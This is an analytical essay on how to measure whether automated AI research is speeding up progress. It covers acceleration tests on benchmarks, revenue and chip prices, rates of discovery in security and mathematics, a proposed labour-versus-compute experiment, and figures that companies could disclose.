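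Changes in cost are weaker evidence of a shift to bespoke research, because distillation can make a fixed ability much cheaper without one. Lines of code are also a poor measure of complexity, because AI-written code can be wordy. The number of settings a company has to choose for each training run would be more informative.

We can learn little about the kind of progress from how a company splits its compute unless it also reports what its experiments are for. Toner and colleagues suggest comparing how much compute is used for experiments designed by people and for those designed by AI, which would show how far managers trust AI's research taste. Also reporting the size of each experiment would help distinguish a search for general methods from a search for small gains.

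A new paradigm might make some of these measurements meaningless. For example, a system that kept learning after its release would have no final training run, so nobody could say how much compute it took to train.

### Testing for an acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests whether progress has sped up on four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of machine learning tasks. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to the early results on each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. It checked how well each curve predicted the next six months of results, then added another result to the fitted data and repeated the process. Testing the curves on later results guards against choosing a complicated one merely because it fits the past.

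Progress had accelerated on every measure except WeirdML. Two straight lines described the results best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved about two to three times as fast. Several curves that keep getting steeper predicted the results almost as well, so the test could not show whether the acceleration was continuing.

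A bend in a chart doesn't show that AI research has become automated, because a general change in how people train and run models can produce the same bend. Reasoning models arrived in 2024, when AI still did little of the research, and developers began using more reinforcement learning and more inference compute at about the same time.

The estimated acceleration also depends heavily on where an analyst places the bend. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports two estimates that Anthropic made from its version of the capabilities index. Progress became 1.86 times as fast with the bend at Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times as fast with the bend at Claude Opus 4.6, which was released only two months before Claude Mythos Preview. The higher figure relies on very little data after the bend.

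### How measurements can mislead

Tests stop being useful once models can solve nearly all of the problems. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes how this affected METR's time horizon. The longest tasks took people about 30 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. METR estimated the model's horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Longer tasks would help, but METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000.

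Gains may also be limited to work that a computer can check. The three measures on which Epoch AI found an acceleration consist mainly of programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning. WeirdML also involves programming, but models get only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers have not focused on training for those conditions. Even in programming, a good score can hide other problems. In March 2026, METR reported in its *Notes* that software maintainers would reject about half of the recent AI solutions that had passed a popular benchmark's automatic tests.

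Outsiders can miss an acceleration if companies keep their best models to themselves for longer. Suppose a company is improving its models twice as fast as before, but over a year its delay before release grows from two months to five. The public sees only nine months of that faster progress during the year, so the pace appears to have risen by a factor of 1.5. For a related reason, the models Anthropic released in 2026 showed less of its acceleration than its internal models did. Toner and colleagues therefore suggest that companies disclose the gap between the models they use and the models they sell.

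Some improvements help more as compute budgets grow, so the gains from a single old one can look like a stream of new ideas, as the transformer's did. To find out whether research has produced something new, an analyst should compare this year's methods with last year's at several fixed compute budgets.

Larger training runs can also produce better models without better research. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the writer Benjamin Todd considers a larger training run one of the likelier explanations for the jump in scores with Mythos Preview. The model cost about five times as much to use, which suggests that it was about five times larger. METR later ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's longer acceleration, but only because it could see the company's figures. Outsiders' estimates of training compute have been very uncertain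 since 2024.

### Revenue and compute prices

Todd also watches revenue, because companies are unlikely to keep paying more for AI unless it becomes more useful to them. The combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026, it was growing at an eightfold annual rate.

Total revenue growth can speed up even if no company's growth does. Suppose one company starts with $10 billion and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts with $1 billion and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, because the faster company makes up more of the total. Todd points out that Anthropic's growing share had this effect. Revenue also depends on prices, marketing and the supply of chips, so it is a better sign of AI's usefulness to customers than of the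 pace of research.

Chip rental prices might reveal more about the value of automated labour. They had usually fallen by about 30% a year, but in early 2026 they rose by about 30% in four months. Todd estimates that an H100 chip, which rented for about $2 an hour, could run about ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5. If each could do work worth $50 an hour, companies might pay up to $500 an hour to rent the chip.

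A chip shortage or demand from customers outside AI research could also raise the price of compute. Whatever the cause, a lasting rise would make experiments more expensive relative to automated labour, which would give companies a stronger incentive to look for techniques that save compute.

### Whether discoveries are coming faster

Counting discoveries avoids some of the problems with benchmarks, because each discovery is a result that people did not have before. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) uses public records from cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to look for a change in the rate of discovery around January 2026.

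| Record | Earlier rate | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security flaws disclosed in cURL, a data-transfer program | 9 in 2025 | 36 by 24 June |
| Security flaws disclosed in OpenSSL, an encryption library | 6 in 2025 | 39 by 5 August |
| Security flaws disclosed in Firefox | 210 in 2025 | 342 by 4 August |
| New combinatorics papers on a public server | 368 a month in 2025 | 743 in July |
| Gains in Stockfish's playing strength | About 50 Elo a year since 2013 | No clear change |

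Disclosures of security flaws accelerated sharply, but the count exaggerates the importance of the change. The more serious categories generally grew less, and the number of flaws that attackers are known to have used grew much more slowly than the number disclosed. That gap may narrow, because attacks can come months or years after disclosure.

In mathematics, the number of papers is a particularly poor measure of discovery. Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, examined papers from many fields and found that they did not seem to contain more figures, tables or theorems than before. METR also checked established lists of open problems and found three that AI had helped to solve in 2026, which it called weak evidence of acceleration. AI systems solved many more famous problems that autumn, including the Riemann hypothesis, so the acceleration in mathematics is now much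 clearer than it was in METR's data.

METR found no clear acceleration in any of its seven records of algorithmic progress. They include the NanoGPT speedrun, a similar contest in image recognition, and the yearly speed gains of Gurobi, a program that solves planning problems. This fits poorly with the prediction that cheap labour will produce many small techniques, because many of these records improve through such techniques. By August, developers of the chess program Stockfish had credited a language model in only one change, which made the program 0.6% faster.

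One possible explanation is that few people had paid agents to work on these problems, whereas companies have spent heavily on finding security flaws. Anthropic alone offered up to $100 million of free model use for finding and fixing them. AI companies may also keep their best algorithms secret. METR suggests both explanations, and adds that some fields may be harder for AI or have worse records. Separating these explanations would require knowing how much each field spends on agents as well as how much it discovers.

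### Separating labour from compute

AI companies have added staff and compute at the same time, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed to progress. Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between them as either 2.58 or about zero from the same data. An experiment that varied staff and compute independently would give much better evidence.

A company could assign similar research teams at random to four groups and ask all of them to reduce the compute needed to reach a fixed score. One group would keep its usual resources, and the other three would get 16 times the labour, 16 times the compute, or 16 times both. Few companies could give a team 16 times as many people, but Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour. That would be cheaper, and most forecasts are about AI labour.

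The table shows two possible results, with the pace of each group relative to a team with its usual resources.

| Labour | Experiment compute | Pace if labour and compute limit each other | Pace if each has diminishing returns on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1× | 1 | 1 |
| 16× | 1× | 1.88 | 1.88 |
| 1× | 16× | 1.88 | 1.88 |
| 16× | 16× | 16 | 3.54 |

Extra labour has the same effect in both cases, so a trial that varied only labour could not tell them apart. If labour and compute act independently, the pace of the group with more of both should equal the product of the two separate gains, or 1.88 × 1.88 = 3.54. A much higher figure would mean that a shortage of each input was limiting the gains from the other, and a lower figure would mean that the two can easily replace each other.

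The two cases give different forecasts. If the company raised labour to 256 times its usual level without adding compute, the pace would be 1.99 in the first case, almost at its ceiling of 2, and 3.54 in the second, where it could still rise.

Large differences in resources also make the experiment practical. Suppose the pace of similar teams typically varies by a factor of two for reasons unrelated to their resources. With 16 times the resources, about four teams per group would be enough to distinguish the two cases at two standard errors. If the company only doubled each input, it would have to distinguish a result of 2 from one of 1.78, which would take about 560 teams per group.

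The same problem affects Cunningham and colleagues' cheaper proposal, a survey of managers, because its questions are about doubling the staff or the compute. With equal weights in the CES formula, doubling labour makes progress 1.41 times as fast if the elasticity is 1, and 1.33 times as fast if it is 0.5. Few managers could judge such a small difference. Asking about a 16-fold increase in labour would be better, because progress would then be 4 or 1.9 times as fast, but managers would have less experience to draw on.

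Teams in the experiment should not see each other's results until the end, because one team's discovery could help the others. The company should also repeat the trial on larger models, in case experiments must grow with the largest training run to stay useful. Even then, a trial lasting a few months could understate what labour can do once teams have time to reorganise around it.

### What companies could publish

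A company could publish several useful numbers without describing a single technique. One is the yearly growth in its software efficiency, measured at a few fixed compute budgets. Another is the growth in its total research spending, adjusted for changes in salaries and chip prices. Suppose spending triples while the average price of research inputs falls by 20%. Real research effort has grown 3.75-fold (3 ÷ 0.8). If software efficiency has grown fourfold over the same period, then

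r = log 4 ÷ log 3.75 ≈ 1.05

This would avoid some of the worst guesses in current estimates of r, but it would still leave out ideas from other companies and universities.

The share of research spending that goes to running automated researchers would be especially informative, but no company has published it. In one of Cunningham and colleagues' models, the benefit of a more capable AI depends on this share. Their figures imply that a one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index is equivalent to having about 15–30% more AI researchers. If those researchers account for half of research spending, total research effort rises by about 7.5–15%.

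With r at about 1, progress sustains itself only if each point raises research effort by about 15%. Automated researchers would therefore have to account for at least half of research spending, and perhaps all of it. This threshold is rough, because the 15–30% figure combines two studies of different tasks and older models, and the calculation assumes that companies divide their spending efficiently. Even so, a company reporting a share of 60% would lead to a very different forecast than one reporting 5%.

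A company could show what kind of progress it was making by publishing the share of its yearly gain that came from the largest improvement and the percentage of a random sample of improvements that worked on a larger model. Toner and colleagues also propose reporting the fraction of improvements for which AI would deserve first authorship. Rivals would learn little from these numbers about how to copy the methods.

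Some figures, such as a detailed breakdown of a company's compute, would reveal more about its strategy. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting for such figures and consider publishing only industry totals. An outside reviewer with access like METR's could also check the underlying records and publish the results as broad ranges. Anthropic's objection to publishing details is much weaker for a broad range, such as a statement that 60–80% of its gains had transferred to a larger model.
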